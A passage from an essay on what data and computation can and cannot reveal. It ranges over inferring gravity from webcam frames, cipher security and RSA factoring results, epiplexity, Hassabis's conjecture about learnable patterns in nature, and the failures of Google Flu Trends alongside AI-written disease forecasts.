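Once D is known, C adds no information about W, so D and C together carry exactly as much information about W as D alone. C alone cannot carry more than the two together, so it cannot carry more than D. Suppose W is whether Newton or Einstein is right. Three uncompressed frames from a 640 × 480 webcam contain about 22 million bits, but if the frames are equally probable under both theories, I(W;D) is zero, and any calculation from them also carries no information about W. Calculation can still be extremely useful, since it may take decades to work out what the data imply, as it does in the story. A system with other knowledge could also reach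 a better conclusion, but the improvement would come from that knowledge.

Yudkowsky accepts limits of this kind. He writes in the story that one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. He objects that people who hear of a limit assume it is close to what humans already achieve. He has a point about the quantity of data. If every bit halved the set of possible theories, 1,000 bits could single out a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, and one webcam frame has more than seven million. But nearly all of those bits describe the apple's skin, the background and the lighting.

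### titotal's objections and the replies

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) and accepted that a system would learn a great deal from the first few frames. For example, if the apple turned slightly between two frames, points near its middle would shift more than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing. A better camera doesn't always help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more than a toy camera does.

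titotal also argues that falling apples look like evidence against Newton. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, yet a film of two falling apples shows both moving down and neither moving towards the other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Starting from rest in a vacuum, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is over ten times smaller, because of a slip in converting the force into an acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

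To explain the fall by attraction between masses, a system would have to suppose that an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view lay below the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is a slightly awkward example for titotal, because Einstein developed general relativity starting from the equivalence principle, which says that nobody inside a small closed laboratory can distinguish steady acceleration from gravity. A system that noticed this ambiguity would have taken Einstein's first step, but the film would give it no reason to go further.

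titotal's essay includes a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Pixels that a program can produce without either theory cannot imply either theory.

These objections address a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the system would give Newtonian gravity a high probability and general relativity a fairly high one, but Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. titotal answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the system could use what it learned from the frames. This seems right. A superintelligence would probably explore curved geometries for their own sake, as the German mathematician Bernhard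 Riemann did decades before Einstein needed them. It might well wonder whether real space is curved, but the apple would have contributed almost nothing to that idea.

How natural general relativity looks depends on what else the reasoner knows. Its equations are short and natural to anyone fluent in the geometry, but that alone doesn't justify giving the theory a high probability in advance. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes giving theories a higher prior probability when they fit principles that experiments have already confirmed. This rule strongly disfavours general relativity given the physics of 1900, but favours it, even before the decisive tests, given the physics of 1915, which included special relativity. A system with only three frames knows much less than a physicist of 1900.

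History gives Yudkowsky some support. Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises the AI researcher Tom Zahavy's argument, which concludes that Einstein's leap did not come from compressing data. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues similarly write in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that the deepest theories often begin where data are sparse or misinterpreted. So a great theory doesn't always require much new data. But Einstein already had the laws of electromagnetism and the well-tested fact that all bodies fall alike, and both came from generations of deliberate experiments.

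A better defence of the claim uses more than the apple's path. A real photograph also records shadows, refraction in drops of water and coloured fringes from the lens. A superintelligence might work from these towards a theory of light, then to electromagnetism and special relativity, from which general relativity is a much shorter step. Three frames probably contain far more about light than about gravity. But an ordinary colour camera reduces the whole spectrum at each point to three numbers, and many different spectra produce the same three. The data-processing inequality implies that no calculation can use those numbers alone to tell such spectra apart.

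### Choosing what to observe

titotal readily grants that a real system would not be confined to a few frames. Even the humans in the story have more than their grids to work with, as a commenter on *That Alien Message: The Animation* points out, since they have a universe's worth of computing and can run physical experiments.

Recent work shows that a short film can be enough to find an equation for an object's motion. *Physics-Grounded Motion Forecasting via Equation Discovery for Trajectory-Guided Image-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes software that tracks an object through a short clip and then searches for an equation that fits the object's path, without a large set of training examples. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) divides similar work among several AI agents, one of which separates the physical quantities from irrelevant texture and lighting. Such methods could find the equation of an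 apple's fall, but that is much less than a theory of gravity.

Wang and colleagues studied how much film is needed to work out the motion of a swinging or springing object slowed by friction. They supplied the form of the equation, and their software had to find its two constants from the pixels. They proved that one clip is enough if the object passes through the same positions at three or more different speeds, as a pendulum does while its swing dies away. A heavily damped object, such as a door with a strong closer, passes each position at most twice, so one clip of it does not meet this condition, but three clips with suitably different speeds do. In one simulation, the true value of both constants was 4. Three clips that met the condition gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three clips that did not, with about the same amount of film, gave 2.35 and 2.76.

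Choosing an experiment works the same way. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put AI models in simulated rooms where one law of physics had changed. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue on its own. Any number of further red-blue collisions would provide zero bits about which explanation is true. A collision between two red balls provides a full bit if the two explanations are equally likely, because swapping leaves both red and flipping turns both blue. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried this, and both balls stayed red.

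Most attempts went worse. Nobody had told the models that a law had changed or asked them to look for one. Astra found the law and supported it with adequate experiments in 16.7 per cent of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models never did both. Claude Opus 5 identified the law equally often, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. When Yang and colleagues stopped Astra from building apparatus, its success rate fell to 4.8 per cent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. A clue and an explicit request to find the law raised the rate to 28.6 per cent.

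*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of experiments more directly. It asked eleven models to find the laws of 22 simulated worlds by placing particles and watching them move. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. In some runs the particles started at random positions instead of ones the models chose. The two strongest models did worse in these runs, but the open models did about the same, which suggests that the open models' choices had been little better than chance. Even the strongest models failed on worlds with hidden particles or extra dimensions, mainly because they experimented too little. Newer models may well do better, since the necessary observations are possible in these worlds.

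A superintelligence that needed to decide between Newton and Einstein could compare two very accurate clocks, one a metre above the other, instead of filming an apple. General relativity predicts that the higher clock will gain about one part in 10¹⁶, or one second in roughly 290 million years, while Newton's theory predicts no difference. As a fraction, this effect is millions of times smaller than the correction to the apple's fall, but the best optical clocks can detect it. No adjustment to the Earth's mass would let Newton's theory explain it.

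## Encrypted messages and structure that looks like noise

Three frames of a falling apple contain no information about whether Einstein or Newton was right. Other data contain plenty of information, but extracting it would take more computation than anyone has. Ciphertext, the encrypted form of a message, can be of either kind, and an eavesdropper usually cannot tell which by looking at it.

An eavesdropper cannot work out a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the ciphertext alone. The sender and receiver share a key of random letters, as long as the message, and use it only once. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. With the key QKZDM, the message NORTH becomes DYQWT. An eavesdropper who tries the key LKWDM on DYQWT gets SOUTH, and the key DJBLP gives APPLE. There are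 26⁵ possible keys, or about 11.9 million, and each turns DYQWT into a different string of five letters. Every five-letter message is therefore possible, and because all the keys are equally likely, the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no reason to prefer one message over another.

In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, named this property perfect secrecy and defined it by the condition

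P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E.

With perfect secrecy, seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message, so the mutual information I(M;E) is zero. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Any ciphertext must decrypt to each possible message under some key, and each key must give only one message, or the receiver would not know which one the sender meant.

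A superintelligence that intercepted DYQWT would need other information to work out the message. It could steal the key, or infer from the sender's habits what she was likely to say. If she carelessly used the same key twice, subtracting one ciphertext from the other would cancel the key and leave the difference between two English messages, which is far from random. The ciphertext also shows that somebody sent a message of a certain length, although Shannon pointed out that sending blank messages can disguise this.

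### Twenty characters of ciphertext

Most encryption uses one short key for a lot of text, because sharing keys as long as the messages is impractical. Smart's textbook *Cryptography* distinguishes information-theoretic security, which the one-time pad has, from computational security, which depends on how much work an attacker can do.

When the key is short, a short stretch of ciphertext is enough to determine the message. Shannon showed this with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount and so has only 26 keys. He enciphered a passage picked at random from a book, beginning with the word "creases". After four letters, two readings remained plausible: PERN, with a probability of 0.63, and the correct one, CREA, with 0.37. After the fifth letter, only CREAS remained plausible.

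Shannon called the amount of ciphertext needed to settle the message the unicity distance. It is approximately

H(K) / D,

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy of the language, the part of each character that a reader could have predicted. A modern cipher might have a 128-bit key. Computers often store a character in 8 bits, but English carries only about 1.5 bits per character, so D is about 6.5 bits. The unicity distance is then 128 / 6.5, or about 20 characters.

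We can see why by counting the wrong keys that would give sensible English. If each wrong key turns the ciphertext into random characters, n characters will look like English with probability about 2^(−6.5n), so the expected number of such keys is about 2^(128 − 6.5n). For 10 characters this is about 9 × 10¹⁸, so the message could be almost anything. For 20 characters it is about 0.25, and for 30 it is less than 10⁻²⁰. Compressing a message before encrypting it removes redundancy and makes the unicity distance longer, but a long enough ciphertext will usually still have only one sensible reading.

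A short encrypted email therefore contains nearly all the information needed to read it. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing could try every key and keep the one that gave English. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to get through all 2¹²⁸. For a 256-bit key, energy becomes an obstacle too. If the machine erased a single bit for each key at room temperature, Landauer's principle would require the energy equivalent of the mass of nearly two billion Suns. (A quantum computer could in principle search the 256-bit keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps.)

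These figures assume that the attacker has to try the keys one by one. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

An attacker can check a proposed key quickly by decrypting the text and seeing whether it makes sense. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, including finding keys, could also be solved quickly, meaning that the work would grow only as some power of the problem's size. Whether P equals NP is still unknown. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research version of Anthropic's model Claude proved a related statement about algebraic formulas, that the classes VP and VNP differ, but this does not settle P versus NP. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not make any cipher safe, because it would guarantee only that some cases are hard, and a cipher must be hard to break for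 almost every key.

RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, shows especially clearly that information can determine an answer that is still hard to compute. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. The public key therefore leaves no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, about the private one. An attacker with a good enough way of factoring could find the private key without seeing a ciphertext.

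Several advances in 2026 reduced the work such attacks require. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common cipher with a shared secret key. Neither result affected systems in use. In September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and in ten days factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that ordinary computers still cannot feasibly factor the 2048-bit numbers in common use. By the usual rough estimate for the best published method, factoring a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

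In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with old 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits or more are still secure against these attacks, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), announcing that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

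According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Discovering them doesn't change the information in a ten-year-old recording of encrypted traffic, but it may greatly reduce the computation needed to read it. More intelligence can therefore move this limit, though nobody knows how far. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI's new skill could leave people with better-tested ciphers, unless it undermines every hard problem that cryptography relies on. He also mentions that we may live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which ciphers with a shared secret key can be secure but public-key encryption cannot. The one-time pad would be safe in any of these cases, because its secrecy does not depend on a hard problem.

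### Berry's paradox

Good ciphertext looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers get the same effect with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string. By definition, no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length) can distinguish the result from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A million-bit string generated from a 128-bit seed has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that, to an observer limited to polynomial time, such strings have nearly as much entropy as coin flips of the same length. What counts as noise therefore depends on the observer's computing power as well as on the question.

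One way to tell whether a random-looking string has a pattern left to find would be to compute its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. No program can do this for every string, and the proof uses a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words" has eleven words, so it seems to define a number that no phrase of fewer than twelve words can define.

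Suppose that a program of 100,000 bits could compute K(x) for any string x. A larger program could use it to go through all strings, shortest first, and print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The larger program needs 100,000 bits for the part that measures complexity and perhaps a few thousand for the rest, so a program of less than 110,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no 100,000-bit program can compute K(x). The same argument rules out longer programs, because replacing the million with a much larger number adds only a few bits to the larger program.

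The American mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related result about proofs in 1974. Every consistent formal system of the usual kind has a constant L such that the system can never prove that a specific string has complexity greater than L, although almost all long strings do. Finzi and colleagues write that L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

A superintelligence that runs on a computer therefore could not have a general procedure for proving that data contain no further pattern. It could still show that a pattern exists by producing a short program that prints the data. It could also run more and more programs for longer and longer, keeping the shortest one that had printed the data. This would eventually find the shortest such program, but the system could not generally tell when it had done so, because a shorter program that was still running might later print the data too.

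Knowing where a string came from can be a better reason to stop looking for a pattern. Fewer than one in a million records of fair coin flips can be shortened by 20 bits or more, however long the record. So someone who watched the coin being tossed can be almost certain, without examining the record, that it contains no worthwhile pattern.

### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", that takes running time into account. It divides the information in data into structure that an observer with limited computation can learn and randomness that the observer cannot predict.

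Imagine sending a large set of data to somebody in two parts. The first is a program that assigns a probability to every possible set of data, and the second is whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the actual data. A better program makes the second part shorter but may itself be longer. For data X and a time limit T, let P* be the program that minimises the expected total,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

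among all programs that can calculate these probabilities, and draw samples from them, within the limit. Here |P| is the program's length in bits. The two quantities are then

- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every string the same probability. The same is true of a pseudorandom string for a polynomial-time observer, if pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. A string that endlessly alternates ones and zeros is low in both.

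Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much information each one learned. Their simpler method plots the network's average prediction error on each new piece of data during training, then measures the area between this curve and its final level. A stricter method counts the bits needed to train a second network from the first. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

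One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | The network quickly learned a simple repeating pattern |
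| 30 | High | Low | The network made no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | The network kept improving with more computing |

All three rules are equally short, and the starting row completely determines the result, so rule 30 looks random only because of the network's limits. When Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only eight steps, a network learned to predict the result perfectly from the starting row, but it was much worse at recovering the starting row from the result. In another test, they hid some of the starting cells. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number hidden, as if the network had to try every combination.

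Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. Networks that predicted the final row directly gradually learned more about these patterns. Networks that worked through the intermediate rows did worse at first, but with enough computing they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Measured epiplexity then fell sharply. Epiplexity therefore depends on the computing available as well as on the data, and a superintelligence with enough computing might need fewer concepts than a weaker system to predict the same thing.

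The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games written as the moves and then the final position, and others on games written as the final position and then the moves. The total Shannon information is the same in either order. But working out how a position arose is harder than following the moves, and the networks that had to do it absorbed more structure. They later did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side had the advantage. Among the kinds of data compared, text had the most epiplexity and small images the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable to the networks.

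These results are compatible with the data-processing inequality, which limits what calculation can reveal about outside facts, such as the result of a friend's coin flip. But the best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would have no uncertainty about it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It used computation to find consequences of the rules it had been given, which is a real gain in knowledge for a bounded observer.

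The measurements are less general than the definition because they show only what particular networks learned with particular amounts of computing. A better method might find structure that these networks missed. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any given task.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on a non-quantum computer. If he is right, nature contains no patterns that behave like good ciphertext.

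He explains his reason in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. Most things in nature, such as cells, mountains and planetary orbits, have stable structures that evolved or survived over time, so they probably contain regularities a neural network could learn. Proteins are his main example. An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to search, yet proteins fold within milliseconds. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures and can now predict a new one in seconds. The heavy computation happens during training, and the resulting model narrows each later search to a few plausible shapes.

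The conjecture does not cover records of coin flips, which have no pattern to find, or facts that left no trace. It also has to exclude encryption. People and their computers are part of nature in the broadest sense, so if the conjecture covered everything they make, it would imply that no cipher with a short key is secure. In the conversation, Hassabis accepts that P versus NP, the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity set limits, and he suspects that P and NP differ. He also speaks more cautiously of "most natural systems".

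The argument from stability has a gap, because a process that runs quickly can still be very hard to learn from its results. Pseudorandom generators, if they exist, are processes of this kind. The speed of protein folding shows only that some fast physical process finds the shape. AlphaFold showed that the shape can also be predicted by learning from examples. Evolution probably made this easier by favouring proteins that fold reliably, but no such selection acts on the molecules in a turbulent river. An observer may be able to learn the river's typical behaviour and still be unable to predict any particular eddy.

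Quantum physics raises a more direct objection. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) proves that, if a conjecture in complexity theory is true, some quantum circuits produce patterns that no efficient classical algorithm can learn to reproduce. Large quantum computers could also factor RSA keys efficiently, so a classical system that could efficiently imitate any quantum computer could break RSA too. Hassabis has a hunch that a simpler description, which a classical computer could model, lies beneath quantum theory. A defender could also reply that these circuits are human inventions and that natural quantum systems may be easier to model.

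Learning theory supplies examples that don't depend on quantum physics. Suppose a rule adds up several measurements, each with its own weight, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, reports that even when such a rule fits 99 per cent of the data, no efficient algorithm can always do noticeably better than guessing, under standard assumptions about computational hardness. This result concerns the worst possible data, which may seldom occur in nature.

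Some patterns are hard to learn by one method but easy by another. A parity rule, for example, depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits in a string is odd or even. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, cannot efficiently learn every parity rule. Ordinary algebra can, if the examples contain no errors. Each example gives one equation, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to identify the rule for a 100-bit string. A superintelligence that could switch methods would find the pattern easily.

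AlphaFold and similar successes are good evidence that learning can work on problems that once looked hopeless, but they are an unrepresentative sample of natural systems. Hassabis says his team looks for problems with a clear objective and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. A fairer test of his conjecture would choose natural systems without checking whether they met these conditions.

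## Google Flu Trends and the choice among millions of signals

Good encryption makes a real pattern look like noise to anyone without enough computing power to find it. People who search large datasets can also mistake noise for a pattern, or find a real pattern that disappears after a few years. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches, is a well-known example.

Every week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness. The results come out one to two weeks late, and Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to fill the gap. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how they built it. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately against the CDC's figures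 for nine regions. Each region had 128 weekly values, from four flu seasons. They ranked the queries by how well they matched weeks left out of the fitting, and kept the top 45 because that number gave the most accurate estimates. The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q),

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)).

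They then tested the model on 42 later weeks of data they had not used to build it. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. (A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation.) The selection used no medical knowledge, yet all 45 queries concerned illness. The top 100 also included queries about high school basketball, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st.

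### The missed wave and the overestimates

A new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in spring 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 during the first wave. Nearly half the searches the model counted were about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and during the pandemic people made fewer of these searches than expected for the amount of flu. The correlation recovered to 0.92 in the second wave, but the estimates were still much too low, which is possible because correlation measures only whether two series move together, not whether they are at the same level.

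Google rebuilt the model with about 160 queries, only 11 of which came from the old one. The new model had a correlation of 0.95 for the first wave, but this was a weak test because Google had used data from those weeks to build it.

The new model then made the opposite mistake and overestimated flu. In a 2014 critique of Flu Trends, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the 2012–13 season were more than double the CDC's figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* adds that Flu Trends put that season's peak three weeks late. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues wrote that such problems are not inherent to big data.

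In the critique, a simple model that used only the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year was more accurate than Flu Trends, with a mean absolute error of 0.311 compared with 0.486. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### The best of 50 million unrelated queries

If none of the 50 million queries had anything to do with flu, most would have a correlation near zero with the CDC's figures. But a few would match well by luck, and a search for the best match would find them.

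We can estimate how good the luckiest match would be. For an unrelated series and n independent values, artanh(r), a stretched version of the correlation r, roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). About one draw in 50 million from a bell curve is 5.5 standard deviations or more above the average. The best of 50 million unrelated queries would therefore have a correlation of about

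r ≈ tanh(5.5 / √(n − 3)).

Among 50 million queries unrelated to flu, the best match to 128 independent weekly flu figures would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.46 by chance. In Solomonoff's terms, picking out one of the 50 million queries takes about 26 bits, but a correlation of 0.46 shortens the description of the flu figures by only about 22 bits, so the match is no evidence of a real connection.

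Weekly flu figures are not independent, however. Each week resembles the one before, and each winter resembles the last. If the 128 weeks contained only as much independent variation as 20 separate values, the formula would give about 0.87, which is slightly low because there are so few values. An exact calculation gives about 0.91. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly argues that two unrelated series are far more likely to match if they are simple trends or cycles than if they have complicated shapes.

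The real model's average correlation over the weeks used to fit it was 0.90, so the fit alone was weak evidence that the queries tracked flu. Matching nine regions was harder than matching one, but all nine have winter at the same time, so queries that merely rose in winter could match them all. The content of the queries was better evidence, because a search that found only lucky matches was unlikely to return 45 queries that all concerned illness.

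The basketball queries matched the flu data partly because the basketball and flu seasons both fall in winter. The match will therefore return every year and fail only when flu arrives at an unusual time. Testing the model on the winter of 2007–08 could not reveal this weakness, because that was another ordinary flu season. The critique says the developers weeded out such queries, but Ginsberg and colleagues report that the cut-off at 45 queries excluded them automatically. Seasonal queries about illness could still have made the cut, and the critique concludes that the first version partly detected winter.

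### When the same searches mean something else

Even a genuine relation can change, which statisticians call drift. Suppose 2 per cent of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, and a new feature on the search page leads each ill person to make three flu-related searches instead of two. Flu-related searches rise by half, and if β₁ is close to 1, the model's estimate rises to about 3 per cent, although no more people are ill.

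Google did make changes of this kind. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with Flu Trends' errors. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the changes caused the errors. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, mentions news coverage of flu as an explanation, and Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that worried healthy people might inflate the estimates. News coverage probably explains part of the 2012–13 peak, but it doesn't explain two years of overestimates well.

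The number of flu-related searches depends on how many people are ill, how often ill people search, and how often healthy people do. Even a superintelligence could not work out all three from the total alone. If it were at Google, it could use other evidence, such as the dates of changes to the search page. It could also hide search suggestions from randomly chosen users and measure how much less they searched.

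The official figures can drift too. Cook and colleagues note that people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, which would have raised the share of visits for flu-like illness even if the share of people who were ill had not changed.

### Patterns that must appear

The mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo think chance patterns are a problem for the whole idea of replacing theories with correlations. They are criticizing a 2008 essay in which Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, claimed that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), they reply that any large enough dataset must contain regularities, whatever it records.

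One of their examples is the string 01100110, which has no three equal digits at evenly spaced positions. Adding a 0 creates three zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates three ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible nine-digit strings of ones and zeros contain such a pattern. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to evenly spaced patterns of any length, provided the string is long enough.

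Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relations. Among any six people, there must be three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If Ann is one of the six, she must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know each other. Otherwise, the three are all strangers. The same argument works in reverse if three of the others are strangers to Ann.

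Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious, because almost all long strings have high Kolmogorov complexity and so count as random.

The theorems are correct, but this conclusion is too strong as a guide to real data. Measurements of flu or planets are not drawn evenly from all possible strings. The patterns that must appear are also weak. A correlation of 0.9 over thousands of independent values need not appear, and in random data it almost never would. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) uses a formula by the mathematician A. W. Goodman to calculate how many correlations must be observed before some of them are not spurious. For example, the formula implies that in any group of 100 people, at least 39,200 of the 161,700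 possible trios all know each other or are all strangers, so finding 39,200 such trios would reveal nothing about the group.

Researchers also have practical ways to sort meaningful patterns from meaningless ones. Over 42 new independent weeks, fewer than one unrelated query in 2,000 would reach a correlation of 0.5. Testing only a few candidates this way eliminates most chance matches, but testing all 50 million would leave nearly 20,000. Prior knowledge helps narrow the candidates to queries with an obvious connection to flu, such as those about fever rather than basketball. Experiments can show whether changing one thing changes another. Calude and Longo accept that mining large databases can enrich science and object only to the claim that it can replace theory and experiment.

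### Epidemic forecasts written by AI

Researchers still use search data to track disease, but alongside official figures. Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, combine Google search trends with traditional surveillance data to predict when outbreaks of several diseases will begin. Search data are up to date, but the link between searches and illness changes over time. Official figures arrive later and can be used to correct for that change.

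Google has also moved from selecting queries to selecting whole forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a program, ERA scores it on past data, and the model then writes new versions of the most promising programs. On COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, ERA's error score was 11 per cent better than that of the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams.

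Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that almost all of this advantage came from a flaw in the test. Recent admissions figures are often incomplete, and later reports correct them. The teams in the ensemble made their forecasts from the first versions. ERA was tested after the season and used the corrected ones, so although the 2024–25 season was in one sense new to its programs, their data contained information that nobody had at the time. ERA and the ensemble scored the same where revisions changed the latest figure by 1 per cent or less, but ERA scored 31 per cent better where they changed it by more than a quarter.

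A live test avoids this problem, because nobody can use corrections that do not exist yet. In the 2025–26 season, a revised version of ERA submitted forecasts every week. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that it consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Bracher and Funk confirm that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. Google Research discloses that the person who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards is a consultant on the project. However, Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that the CDC's own evaluation also ranked Google's model first for flu hospital admissions. The CDC's ensemble came seventh of 39 models.

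CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that forecasts still got worse when flu trends changed quickly. The ensemble's 95 per cent ranges missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many models for the 2024–25 season predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early.

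### One new flu season a year

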